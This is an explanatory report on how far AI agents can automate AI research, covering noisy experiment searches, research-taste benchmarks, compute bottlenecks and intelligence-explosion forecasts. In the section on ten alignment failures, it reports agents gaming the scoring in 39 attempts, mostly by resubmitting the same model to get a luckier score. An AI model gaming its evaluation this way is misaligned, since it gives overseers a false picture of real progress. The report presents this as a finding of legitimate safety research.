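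Some ideas fail on small models and work on large ones. Owen (2024), in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, quotes a researcher who said that some new training methods had never worked on small models "but now work". A laboratory that rejects every idea that fails a small test would miss these methods. Such methods are hard to count because laboratories have little reason to pay for a large test of an idea that has already failed a small one.

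Lourie and colleagues think poor tuning causes much of the trouble. In their experiments, only 7.9% of randomly chosen settings for the smallest models came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million parameters. A researcher who tries a few settings is much more likely to misjudge an idea on a small model than on a large one. When Lourie and colleagues tried 4 or 16 settings at each size, they could not find a reliable trend. With 64, the trend was visible but imprecise.

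Lourie and colleagues tested their approach on a question that had taken the field almost three years to settle: whether to place a network's normalization layers before or after its main operations. These layers keep the numbers inside the network within a reasonable range. Placing them before works better, especially in deep networks, but a well-known 2019 study had found the opposite for some translation tasks. Lourie and colleagues reached the answer researchers now accept using models with at most 134 million parameters. All their runs together used about as much compute as 4.6 runs of a billion-parameter model.

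Even with careful tuning, the trend gets less reliable the further researchers extend it. When Lourie and colleagues repeated their estimates with different samples of runs, the estimates agreed well for small models but diverged for much larger ones. In the normalization test, one way of extending the trends suggested that the worse design would eventually perform better. Their method also applies only to changes in the model. If researchers change the training data, a lower prediction error no longer reliably means a more capable model, so the method would have been little help in choosing nanochat's new dataset.

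Test models may not need to be very large, at least for choosing a learning rate. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) found that a learning rate tuned on a model with 58 million parameters was slightly worse than the best one for a model with 483 million. A rate tuned on a model with 136 million was almost as good as the best. But the best rate changed when the larger model trained for more steps, so a short test can still lead to the wrong rate for a long run.

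Karpathy had a similar problem with batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. He had tuned it on a 12-layer model, but a 26-layer model worked better with a batch twice as large. He then wrote a rule that calculates the batch size from the model's depth. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) applies the same idea to optimizers. It finds that gains can stay consistent if researchers adjust the settings properly for each model size, a more optimistic result than that of Wen and colleagues. Some of the shrinkage in gains may therefore come from how researchers scale up a method rather than from the method itself.

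### Keeping the best of hundreds of noisy runs

Two identical training runs can give different scores, so a useless change sometimes looks like an improvement. Suppose an agent tries 700 changes, none of which has any effect, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. The first change has a 1 in 2 chance of beating the original. The second has a 1 in 3 chance of beating both earlier scores, and the last has a 1 in 701 chance of beating all 700. The expected number of changes that the agent keeps is

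1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

The agent would therefore report about six discoveries without having found anything. A slightly harmful change can get through in the same way.

nanochat shows how large the noise can be. Karpathy trained the same 24-layer model seven times and scored it on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268. GPT-2's score is 0.2565, so four of the seven models beat it and three didn't. Autoresearch uses bits per byte instead, which Karpathy says is less noisy.

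The best protection against mistaking luck for improvement is to repeat the test with new runs. Karpathy trained the 24-layer model with the agent's changes five times, and its average CORE score was 0.269, compared with 0.257 for the seven earlier runs. If the noise was the same in both groups, the difference is about four times its standard error, which is very unlikely to be luck. The changes helped as a group, but this doesn't show that each of the 20 did.

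Prime Intellect, an AI company, found useless changes in its own automated search. After the agents had finished, removing components that were "actually hurting" lowered the record by about 20 training steps. This pruning took about 5% of the runs.

Repeated testing on the same text creates another problem, because some of the changes an agent keeps may improve scores only on that text. VentureBeat reports that one user asked Karpathy whether hundreds of experiments would eventually "spoil" the text that autoresearch uses for scoring. The CORE results are reassuring because CORE uses different tests. Researchers can also set aside some text that the agent never uses and score only the final model on it.

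A laboratory can easily repeat a run that costs 25 cents, but seven runs the size of GPT-4 would cost about $240 million to $350 million at nanochat's price per operation. Because noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of runs, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. A laboratory therefore has to rely mostly on what it learned from smaller models when it trains its largest ones.

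### What else fills a researcher's week

Waiting for runs is only part of the turnaround time. *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024), published by Epoch AI in August 2024, reports interviews with eight AI researchers about their work and how much of it AI might automate. Most considered choosing a hypothesis extremely important but seemed to spend little time on it. Writing and debugging code took much longer. One researcher had spent at least a month implementing variants of a single technique, and another expected to need five rounds of debugging for a complicated method.

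Only two of the eight researchers described running experiments as a major task, and both worked on large experiments. One of them kept a detailed spreadsheet of training jobs and had to consult the scheduling software's manual to submit them. People who run large jobs also have to watch for hardware faults and check that training is going well. The researchers who worked on small experiments barely mentioned these tasks. Most of the researchers also spent time reading other people's work and discussing their own with colleagues.

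Some of this work affects the quality of the feedback as well as its speed. One researcher pointed out that when an agent reports that a new design has failed, it is hard to tell whether the design is bad or the agent made a mistake in the code. Another thought that researchers had to write the code themselves to understand the results. Eight people are too few to show how AI researchers in general divide their time, and the interviews took place before agents could do much of the coding.

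Faster coding shortens small experiments by a far larger proportion than large ones. Suppose a researcher needs two days to write and debug the code for a five-minute run, and an agent can do the same work in ten minutes. The turnaround time falls from two days to 15 minutes. If the run takes 95 days instead, the turnaround time falls by only about 2%.

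## How much of AI research can be automated with quick feedback alone?

AI agents can now code a small experiment, run it and read the result within minutes. But AI research also involves decisions that no short experiment can settle, such as which problem a laboratory should work on for the next six months. Agents that learn only from quick results could still automate most of the field if most of its work resembles small experiments, or if practice on small experiments also makes them better at the larger decisions.

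### Which parts are cheap to check?

*AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), by a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, groups software and research tasks by who can check them. On some tasks, an agent can easily check its work as it goes, for example by running a program's tests. On others, a developer can score the finished work for training, but the agent can't easily check it along the way. The rest are hard for anyone to check. Performance seems to drop most when agents can't check their own work.

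Checks that need little time or compute help an AI agent both in training and in later use. In training, a developer can score huge numbers of attempts automatically and reward the good ones. When the agent does real work, it can write tests, see which ones its program fails, fix the program and test it again until the budget runs out.

Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps and an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of them. Its chance of finishing without a mistake is 0.99<sup>1000</sup>, or about 1 in 23,000. If tests reveal 99% of the mistakes and the agent fixes those, only one step in 10,000 leaves a mistake unfixed, and the chance of finishing with none is 0.9999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 90%. An agent with unreliable judgement can therefore finish a very long project if it can see its mistakes.

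The table below applies this to AI research, using Redwood Research's examples.

| Work | Can an agent check it cheaply? |
|---|---|
| Writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment | Yes, by comparing it with the slow version on a small model |
| Building well-specified internal tools | Yes |
| Testing prompts against a cheap benchmark | Yes |
| Building practice environments for training models | Perhaps, but a flawed environment can look fine |
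| Collecting and processing training data | Perhaps |
| Speeding up a full-scale training run | No, because the test is itself an expensive run |
| Choosing, designing and interpreting most experiments | No, because this takes judgement, expensive runs or both |

Redwood Research concludes that little of today's AI research is both quick to check and possible without new ideas. Agents that excelled only at this kind of work would speed up research moderately before something else limited progress. The estimate is uncertain because companies may find ways to turn more of their research into such work.

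### Months of software, days of research

The Redwood researcher tried publicly available models on two software projects that would each take people 3 to 30 years of work. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. In one project, their software came close to or beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and lacked some features. The researcher spent an hour or two writing guidance beforehand and sometimes had to remind the agents of their priorities or tell them to keep going.

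The same set-up did much worse on a hard AI research task, which was to improve something that people had already optimised heavily. The agents made about as much progress as a strong professional would in a few days to just over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas, choosing which to investigate and deciding how much time to give each. They spent most of their time on small adjustments.

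These are one person's estimates for tasks that the post doesn't name, so nobody else can check them. The comparison is also confounded, because an optimised system has fewer easy improvements left than a new program. But the result for software fits MirrorCode, where a model completed a project that would take a person weeks.

One objection is that the software projects are easy because they divide into small pieces. A large program may have hundreds of features that an agent can add and test one at a time, so a year of work is more like 250 one-day tasks than one year-long task. Redwood Research accepts much of this and says that a lot of software is "just a large number of different things that need to get done". Programs that depend on difficult algorithms, or on many computers working together, are harder to build this way.

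The objection is a good reason not to infer from these projects that agents can handle any year-long task. But the finished software is just as useful, and some AI research divides up in the same way. Karpathy's autoresearch agent improved nanochat through about 20 separate changes, each of which it could test in minutes.

### What agents achieve when they have a score

In 2024 METR compared AI agents with human experts on RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine learning engineering, such as making a training program run faster. Each problem has a numerical score, so people and agents can measure their progress as they work. With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours, spread over several attempts, they scored twice as high as the agents.

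Newer models keep finding improvements for longer. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models up to 40 hours of GPU time on similar problems. Older models such as o1, from 2024, often struggled to improve much on their first solution. GPT-5 was still improving its solution after 30 hours in 21% of its runs, and Claude Fable 5.1 in 43%.

In July 2026, METR proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a human researcher make the same progress. The agent is better value only below that budget.

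METR tried the expenditure horizon measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. After interviewing two frequent contributors, METR estimated that making training 1% faster takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or roughly $2,500. The agents started from a record of just under 86 seconds, set in March 2026. After more than $10,000 of spending, METR estimated the agents' expenditure horizons at between zero and $3,000. At the estimated human rate, $3,000 of work would make training 1.2% faster.

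GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains vanished when METR repeated the measurements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found real improvements, but then fell behind what people would have achieved with the same money. METR's explanation is that an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement. It finds these quickly, and paying for a second agent doesn't help much because it looks for the same ones.

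### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

Agents do better on problems that people have optimised less thoroughly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested them on reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong).

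For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read about earlier attempts, proposed a training method and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. It then received scores on three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

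The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, the ordinary average is 33% but the geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore couldn't succeed by fixing the behaviour in only some of the tests. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

The agents reduced all ten failures. Their top methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the researchers confirmed the gains on models up to 4.7 times as large.

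Chen and colleagues asked 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

But the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, which probably explains much of the result. The agents' best method was chosen from about 150, while there were only about four human ideas per failure. Suppose both groups' ideas were equally good on average and their scores followed the same bell curve. The best of 150 would be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about 1.0, so the agents would usually win even without better judgement. Chen and colleagues also don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

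A second experiment gives better evidence about the value of human guidance. The researchers started 30 runs from human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups reached similar scores. The starting point of the search may not matter much when a test takes half an hour.

The researchers caught agents exploiting the scoring in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a better score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from the 39 attempts.

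In an early test on a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, the unfinished Opus scored 65% on an automated test of its behaviour, compared with 72% for the released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training. This suggests that the approach can also work on larger models, but only for failures that researchers already know how to measure.

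### Judging ideas before anyone has tested them

An agent can learn from a benchmark score which of its ideas worked, but a laboratory with a limited budget also has to choose among ideas nobody has tried. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined whether models can make that choice for AI safety research.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final benchmark contains 92 pairs of proposals that the researchers felt confident about and whose scores differed by at least two points. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

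The sample is small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. If ten models guessed at random, the best would score about 58% on average. Fable 5's 60% is therefore weak evidence of any skill at this task, and a score somewhat below 50% may be bad luck. The results show more clearly that models which are very good at coding have not become good at predicting these researchers' preferences.

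Nobody carried out the proposed projects, so those preferences may be wrong. Baig and colleagues estimated that researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions were introduced and the confident judgements selected. Experts who agree so little can't all be good judges of which project will succeed.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) instead uses papers from 2026 as the standard for research proposals written by language models. Six models read work published up to 2025 in four fields and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. They chose the same topics and methods as human researchers but rarely the same specific approaches. Experts who didn't know who had written each proposal rated the AI proposals lower than the human ones, especially on their chance of success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst, so the models probably weren't finding good ideas that people had missed.

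*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI models with a leading political scientist on research in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than his published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions. This does not necessarily conflict with the *IdeaTaste* result. *IdeaTaste* measures whether a model anticipates what a whole field will do, and a model can do this for broad topics without having an unusually good question of its own.

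### Judging experiments by their results

TasteVal measures a narrower part of research taste, using results rather than opinions. The problem is fixed, and a model has to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. A separate agent writes and runs all the code, so the model's coding ability makes little difference. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, with at least two on each of the eight problems. They used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard.

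Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

compute the expert needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach the same score

If the expert takes 40 GPU-hours and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). It cost about $280 per attempt, including the GPU, compared with about $9,100 for an expert.

The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Their final scores have doubled about every 15 months throughout. The two trends can differ because each further gain on a problem takes more compute. If each doubling of compute adds one point and an expert ends with ten, a model that ends with 11 has scored only 10% more. But it reached ten points with half the compute, so its multiplier is 2.

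Jaffe and Sherburn found no component new to the research literature in the 540 submissions they classified or in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human experts' submissions had none either, and most combined existing methods. The test therefore shows that a model can beat experts at this sort of work, but not how it would compare with someone who invents a new method.

The problems also give unusually good feedback, since scoring usually takes under ten minutes and has little noise. In an experiment on four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data. The multiplier of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts never worked under these conditions, so they might have done worse too. But an older model's multiplier fell by a similar proportion, which suggests that clear scores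 account for a good part of the models' success.

The transcripts also show that Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The best human researchers first measured how much identical runs differed, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Repeating few experiments does little harm when scores are precise, but it would be a serious problem in research with noisy results.

### Does research taste need slow feedback?

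Some researchers expect AI's research taste to lag well behind its coding ability, because laboratories have few chances to learn which directions succeed and may wait months for each answer. Redwood Research points out that developers generally can't afford to train agents by trial and error on experiments as expensive as those the agents will run at work. It also estimates that taste depends largely on pretraining, which improves two to three times more slowly than AI as a whole.

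Slow experiments would also weaken the kind of search that succeeded on the ten alignment failures. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. Five agents can test about 150 methods in two days if training takes 30 minutes. If each test took three days, they would need 90 days.

Another view is that a model can learn taste from many small experiments. Each one gives it practice at predicting results, and a researcher who can predict results can skip experiments that will fail. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by having models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. The simplest guess, that the score will be the same as last time, had an average error of 0.61 on their scale. Random variation makes an average error below about 0.21 impossible. The best models have closed about half of the gap between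 these two errors, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by late 2030.

Agents may also be able to make up for poor taste with speed and thoroughness. The Redwood researcher had agents complete parts of safety research projects that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. Their judgement was often bad, so the researcher had them investigate far more than a person would, and much of this extra work turned out to have little value. According to Redwood Research, a lot of current AI progress comes from fairly uninteresting work, and very fast engineers with mediocre taste would help a lot with it.

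Whether it makes financial sense for an AI agent to make up for weaker ideas by running more tests depends on the cost of each test. Suppose that one in five of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in 50 of an agent's. To find one that works, the researcher needs five tests on average and the agent needs 50. With half-hour tests on a GPU that costs $3 an hour, the researcher spends $7.50 and the agent $75, which is less than the researcher earns in an hour. If each test requires training a series of small models for $65,000, the researcher spends $325,000 and the agent $3.25 million.

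More thinking can replace some of these tests. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking while it waited for experiments to finish. The model then began writing down numerical predictions and deciding in advance when to stop a failing experiment. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38% and its total cost by 53%, although the gain in the multiplier could have been due to chance.

For experiments with quick, clear scores, the evidence now favours the view that models can learn taste without slow feedback. In spring 2026, Redwood Research thought AI was at least several years from using expensive resources more efficiently than the best human experts. By October, Opus 5.5 was using compute more efficiently than experts on TasteVal. Those experts may not be the best in the field, and a single-GPU experiment is cheap by a laboratory's standards, but progress on this skill has been much faster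 than Redwood's estimate implied.

The evidence doesn't yet extend to choosing problems or to experiments that cost millions of dollars. A laboratory could use its own records to test a model on the expensive experiments. It could show the model the small-scale results for ideas that the laboratory later tried in large training runs, and see whether the model picks out the successful ideas more accurately than the laboratory's researchers did at the time.

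### Taste in the AI Futures Project's forecast

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) treats taste as a separate skill and describes three stages in its forecast. First, AI automates coding, so experiments take less work to set up. Then its taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's, so it can do all AI research without people. Finally, it improves itself until it is far better than people at almost all intellectual work, which the forecasters call superintelligence.

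Taste matters so much in this model because a company that has automated coding still has limited compute for experiments. Faster coding then helps less and less, while better taste gets more progress from each experiment. The model can produce a "taste-only singularity", in which better taste alone makes each doubling of AI capability come sooner than the last.

As a simplification, suppose each doubling takes twice as much research effort as the one before, because good ideas get harder to find. If taste also improves enough with each doubling to make experiments 2.5 times as productive, the next doubling takes 2 / 2.5, or 80%, as long. A 12-month doubling is then followed by one of 9.6 months and another of 7.7 months. If better taste makes experiments only 1.6 times as productive, each doubling takes 25% longer than the last, and progress slows unless something else makes up for it.

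In its delayed second-quarter update for 2026, AI Futures Project makes three estimates of when an automated coder will arrive, based on METR's time horizons, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up those companies' programmers. For the third, Kokotajlo's central estimates are that AI makes programmers twice as fast today, that the gain above normal speed doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes log<sub>2</sub>(19) = 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the automated coder would arrive in spring 2028.

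The three methods give similar dates, and the forecasts are slightly earlier than in April. The forecasters still disagree about how much to trust them. Brendan Halstead's version of the model gives a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, but he lowers this to 60% to allow for factors the model leaves out. All the forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically possible, with no government slowdown.

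Early TasteVal results persuaded one of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, to assume that AI's taste will improve faster. Kokotajlo left his own estimate alone because it was already higher. Jaffe and Sherburn then put their final measurement into the model in place of Kokotajlo's estimate:

| Result of the model | Kokotajlo's estimate of taste | TasteVal's measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a taste-only singularity | 51% | 88% |
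| Median date for superintelligence | mid-2030 | late 2028 |
| Chance of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

Jaffe and Sherburn call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that the recent trend continues, that taste improves as fast in large experiments as in small ones, and that skill at choosing problems improves as fast as skill at designing experiments. The last assumption may fail if choosing problems requires slower feedback, and superintelligence would then arrive later than the table indicates.

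## Do slow and expensive experiments set the pace of AI research?

Even an AI agent with excellent research taste has to wait for its experiments to finish, and somebody has to pay for them. Cotra argued in 2022 that automating most machine learning research would make the field many times faster. One reader objected that this treated researchers' labour as the main bottleneck. The reader thought compute limited even many small experiments, and large ones much more. Recent records on two well-known tests, one of mathematics and one of general knowledge, had come from combining simple, mostly familiar techniques with enormous amounts of compute.

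If a ten-week project includes five weeks of waiting for runs, researchers who think infinitely fast still need five weeks. To more than double their pace, they would need fewer or shorter runs.

### What five AI researchers expected

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. In March 2024, the interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at their company. The copies would have the same skills but think 30 times as fast, so the company would have 900 times as much labour. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its usual rate.

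Most of the five said the main limit was the time experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queueing for compute, so more labour would not bring an enormous speed-up. Overall, they guessed that AI progress might be between 2 and 20 times as fast. The table converts their individual estimates into multiples of the normal pace.

| Researcher | One past project | Next 3 to 5 years of progress | Longer periods |
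|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 to 2.5 over 10 years of progress, 3 over 30 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 | 3.3 | No estimate |
| 3 | 8 to 11, possibly much more | No estimate | 20 over 60 years |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 to 3.3 over 10 years |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 | 5 to 10 over 10 years |

They even disagreed about whether the speed-up would grow or shrink. One researcher thought the easy improvements would run out unless compute grew too. Another expected a discovery as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, within three to ten years, and thought plentiful labour would greatly speed up the search for it.

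These are guesses by five people from the interviewers' networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. The scenario was also generous, because it gave the company extra compute to run the copies. A real company has to choose between running more AI researchers and running more experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore treats these two uses of compute as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour, training compute and data.

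### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a laboratory runs 100 experiments a month and finds ten improvements, then gets ten times as much labour but no more compute. If the extra thinking lets it choose much better experiments, it might find 40 improvements from the same 100 runs. Labour has partly replaced compute, so economists would call the two substitutes. If the experiments were already well chosen, the laboratory might find only 12 improvements and gain little from adding still more labour, which would make labour and compute complements.

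Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. Values above 1 mean substitutes and values below 1 mean complements. If labour and compute matter equally at the start, a standard formula for research effort is

effort = [½ × C<sup>ρ</sup> + ½ × L<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

C and L are compute and labour as multiples of their starting levels. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(C × L). When σ is 0, effort equals the smaller of C and L. In the next table, compute stays fixed while labour increases.

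| σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 30 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 240 |

If σ is 0.5, more labour can at most double the effort. σ matters much more for a 900-fold increase in labour than for a tenfold one. If progress is proportional to effort, the range of 2 to 20 from Forethought's interviews corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and just under 1.

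### Two answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the past choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations, from the decade to 2024, each cover one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of employees, the average wage, the amount of research compute and the price of renting it.

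The method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can replace labour with compute will buy much more compute per employee. If σ is 2, doubling wages relative to the price of compute quadruples the compute per employee. If σ is zero, the company doesn't change the ratio.

Compute became far cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute (σ) is 2.58, which implies that the two are strong substitutes.

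But the companies' largest models were growing too. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, each test can get more expensive even while the price of a single operation falls. For their second estimate, Whitfill and Wu therefore replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could afford, which is proportional to

research compute / training compute

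This time the estimate of σ was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). σ cannot be negative in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, adding researchers would achieve nothing without more near-frontier experiments.

The second estimate depends heavily on a rough assumption. Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for how companies divide their compute, from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio varied. The first estimate also has a problem. If raw compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't change the result, but doing so reverses the result.

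Both estimates also describe companies that added research labour by hiring people. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed no research labour before 2025, so the data can't show what happens when labour grows tenfold in a year.

The difference matters most for the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms faster and faster on a fixed amount of hardware. If σ is above 1, this can happen as long as the returns to research don't diminish too quickly. If σ is below 1, the fixed compute eventually limits research effort, and an explosion is possible only if each proportional improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without any help from AI. Some models don't address this question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence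 Explosion* (2026) leaves out experiment compute and acknowledges that it therefore can't describe when a shortage of compute would prevent an explosion.

### Getting more from the same compute

The researchers Forethought interviewed suggested several ways to learn more from limited compute. One is to run experiments at the smallest scale that still gives a useful answer. Their estimates of how much this would speed up the experimental part of a project ranged from 5% to tenfold. Small experiments would also benefit most from faster coding.

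Another way to get more progress from the same compute is to choose and design experiments better. One researcher suggested that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest. If the best 10 of every 100 produce half of all progress, a laboratory that could recognise such experiments in advance, and find enough of them to run nothing else, would progress five times as fast. A sceptical researcher replied that many people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much they can improve. Estimates of the gain from better design ranged from 10% to fivefold.

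AI researchers could also stop unpromising runs early. If 80% of experiments fail, and the laboratory can stop each failure after a quarter of its planned run, the average experiment uses 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40% as much compute. The laboratory can therefore run 2.5 times as many experiments with the same compute. This works only if early results reliably predict final ones, but the ranking of two training methods can reverse late in a run.

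More efficient algorithms can make every experiment cheaper. One researcher thought that lower-precision arithmetic, changes to model design, better-chosen data and better optimizers could each double the speed. If those gains were independent, they would combine to a 16-fold speedup, and a laboratory could run 16 times as many experiments like last year's.

That argument is weaker if experiments have to use models close to the frontier. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms improve the main training run by the same proportion as the experiments. A laboratory that could run three full-size tests before the improvement can still run only three, although each now produces a better model. Better algorithms therefore ease the shortage only to the extent that researchers can learn what they need from models that fall further behind the largest ones.

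Some methods barely help small models but help large ones a lot. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, examines how this could mislead forecasters, who often estimate the returns to research by dividing past growth in algorithmic efficiency by growth in research inputs. Training runs were growing over the same period, so some of the measured gain may have come from using the new methods at a larger scale. Davidson gives an invented example in which a company's 2026 methods are about three times as efficient as its 2025 methods on a 2026-sized run, but only 2.5 times as efficient on a 2025-sized run. A company whose hardware had stopped growing would get only the smaller gain.

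Davidson thinks the correction is small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, before training runs have grown much. He asks companies to publish the figures needed to settle the question.

Some useful work needs little compute. The interviewed researchers mentioned better prompts, better software for agents and many more specialised models made by fine-tuning (a short period of extra training). AI workers could also earn money for the company to spend on more chips.

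### Lambert's other brakes

Compute may not be the only limit. In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert says he doesn't expect the AI 2027 scenario, in which AI eventually makes AI research 100 times as fast. He thinks such a speedup would be possible only if inefficient computation and the difficulty of writing code were all that held research back, but that much real research consists of looking through data, developing intuitions and sometimes gambling on a large run. He expects agents to be good at improving a narrow score, but doubts that this leads to ideas like training GPT-3.

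Lambert sees data as the main source of progress and as particularly hard to automate. While working on an open model called Tülu 3, he and his colleagues found that a small dataset for teaching the model to follow instructions also improved its mathematics and reasoning. He calls this a lucky find. He also thinks that improvements get smaller as AI products gain more parts, such as search and memory, and that companies short of compute are unlikely to give billions of dollars' worth of it to AI researchers.

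Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, support the first part of his argument about data. They trained small models using different combinations of each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. But their largest runs used only 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which costs about $17 at nanochat's price per operation. If gains from data show up in runs this cheap, AI agents may be able to search for better data much as they search for better code.

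One commenter, who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely, replied to Lambert that AI 2027 already allows for messy research. In the scenario, AI systems that automate all the coding make research only five times as fast, and the commenter expected them to make it about three times as fast. Later systems, which beat people at every part of AI research, including work on data, make it 25 times as fast. Without AI's help, people would need about five years to get from the first kind of system to the second. The dispute is therefore partly about how long that step takes, as well as how much compute a laboratory has.

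Lambert also predicted that AI would improve a lot without obviously accelerating. In 2026, AI progress did accelerate on some important measures.

### How much of the 2026 acceleration came from AI labour?

In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss, or prediction error, of 13 models since GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, of METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Their sevenfold figure is the ratio of these two rates.

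Steady growth in compute would not produce this pattern. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes a roughly constant share of the error that training can remove. If one increase lowers that part of the error from 0.50 to 0.35, the next lowers it only to about 0.25. The error should therefore fall more slowly over time, unless compute starts growing faster or the company finds better methods or data.

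But OpenAI's pretraining had not been improving steadily. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that it then changed little until GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and began improving again with GPT-5.3. Much of the sevenfold difference comes from comparing 2026 with a period that included this plateau.

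gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that doesn't need AI researchers. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research all at once, and used compute that it could have used earlier. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as the result of two years of research, and its date fits the bend in METR's graph. gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, but thinks other explanations should have to beat it.

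The timing also makes it unlikely that AI labour caused the initial break. Huxiu reports that in March 2026, OpenAI's agents could complete, without help, only 23% of tasks lasting two to four hours. By October they could complete 46%, and OpenAI credits its coding agent, Codex, with contributing to insights about pretraining. AI labour could therefore be a growing part of why the loss has kept falling quickly.

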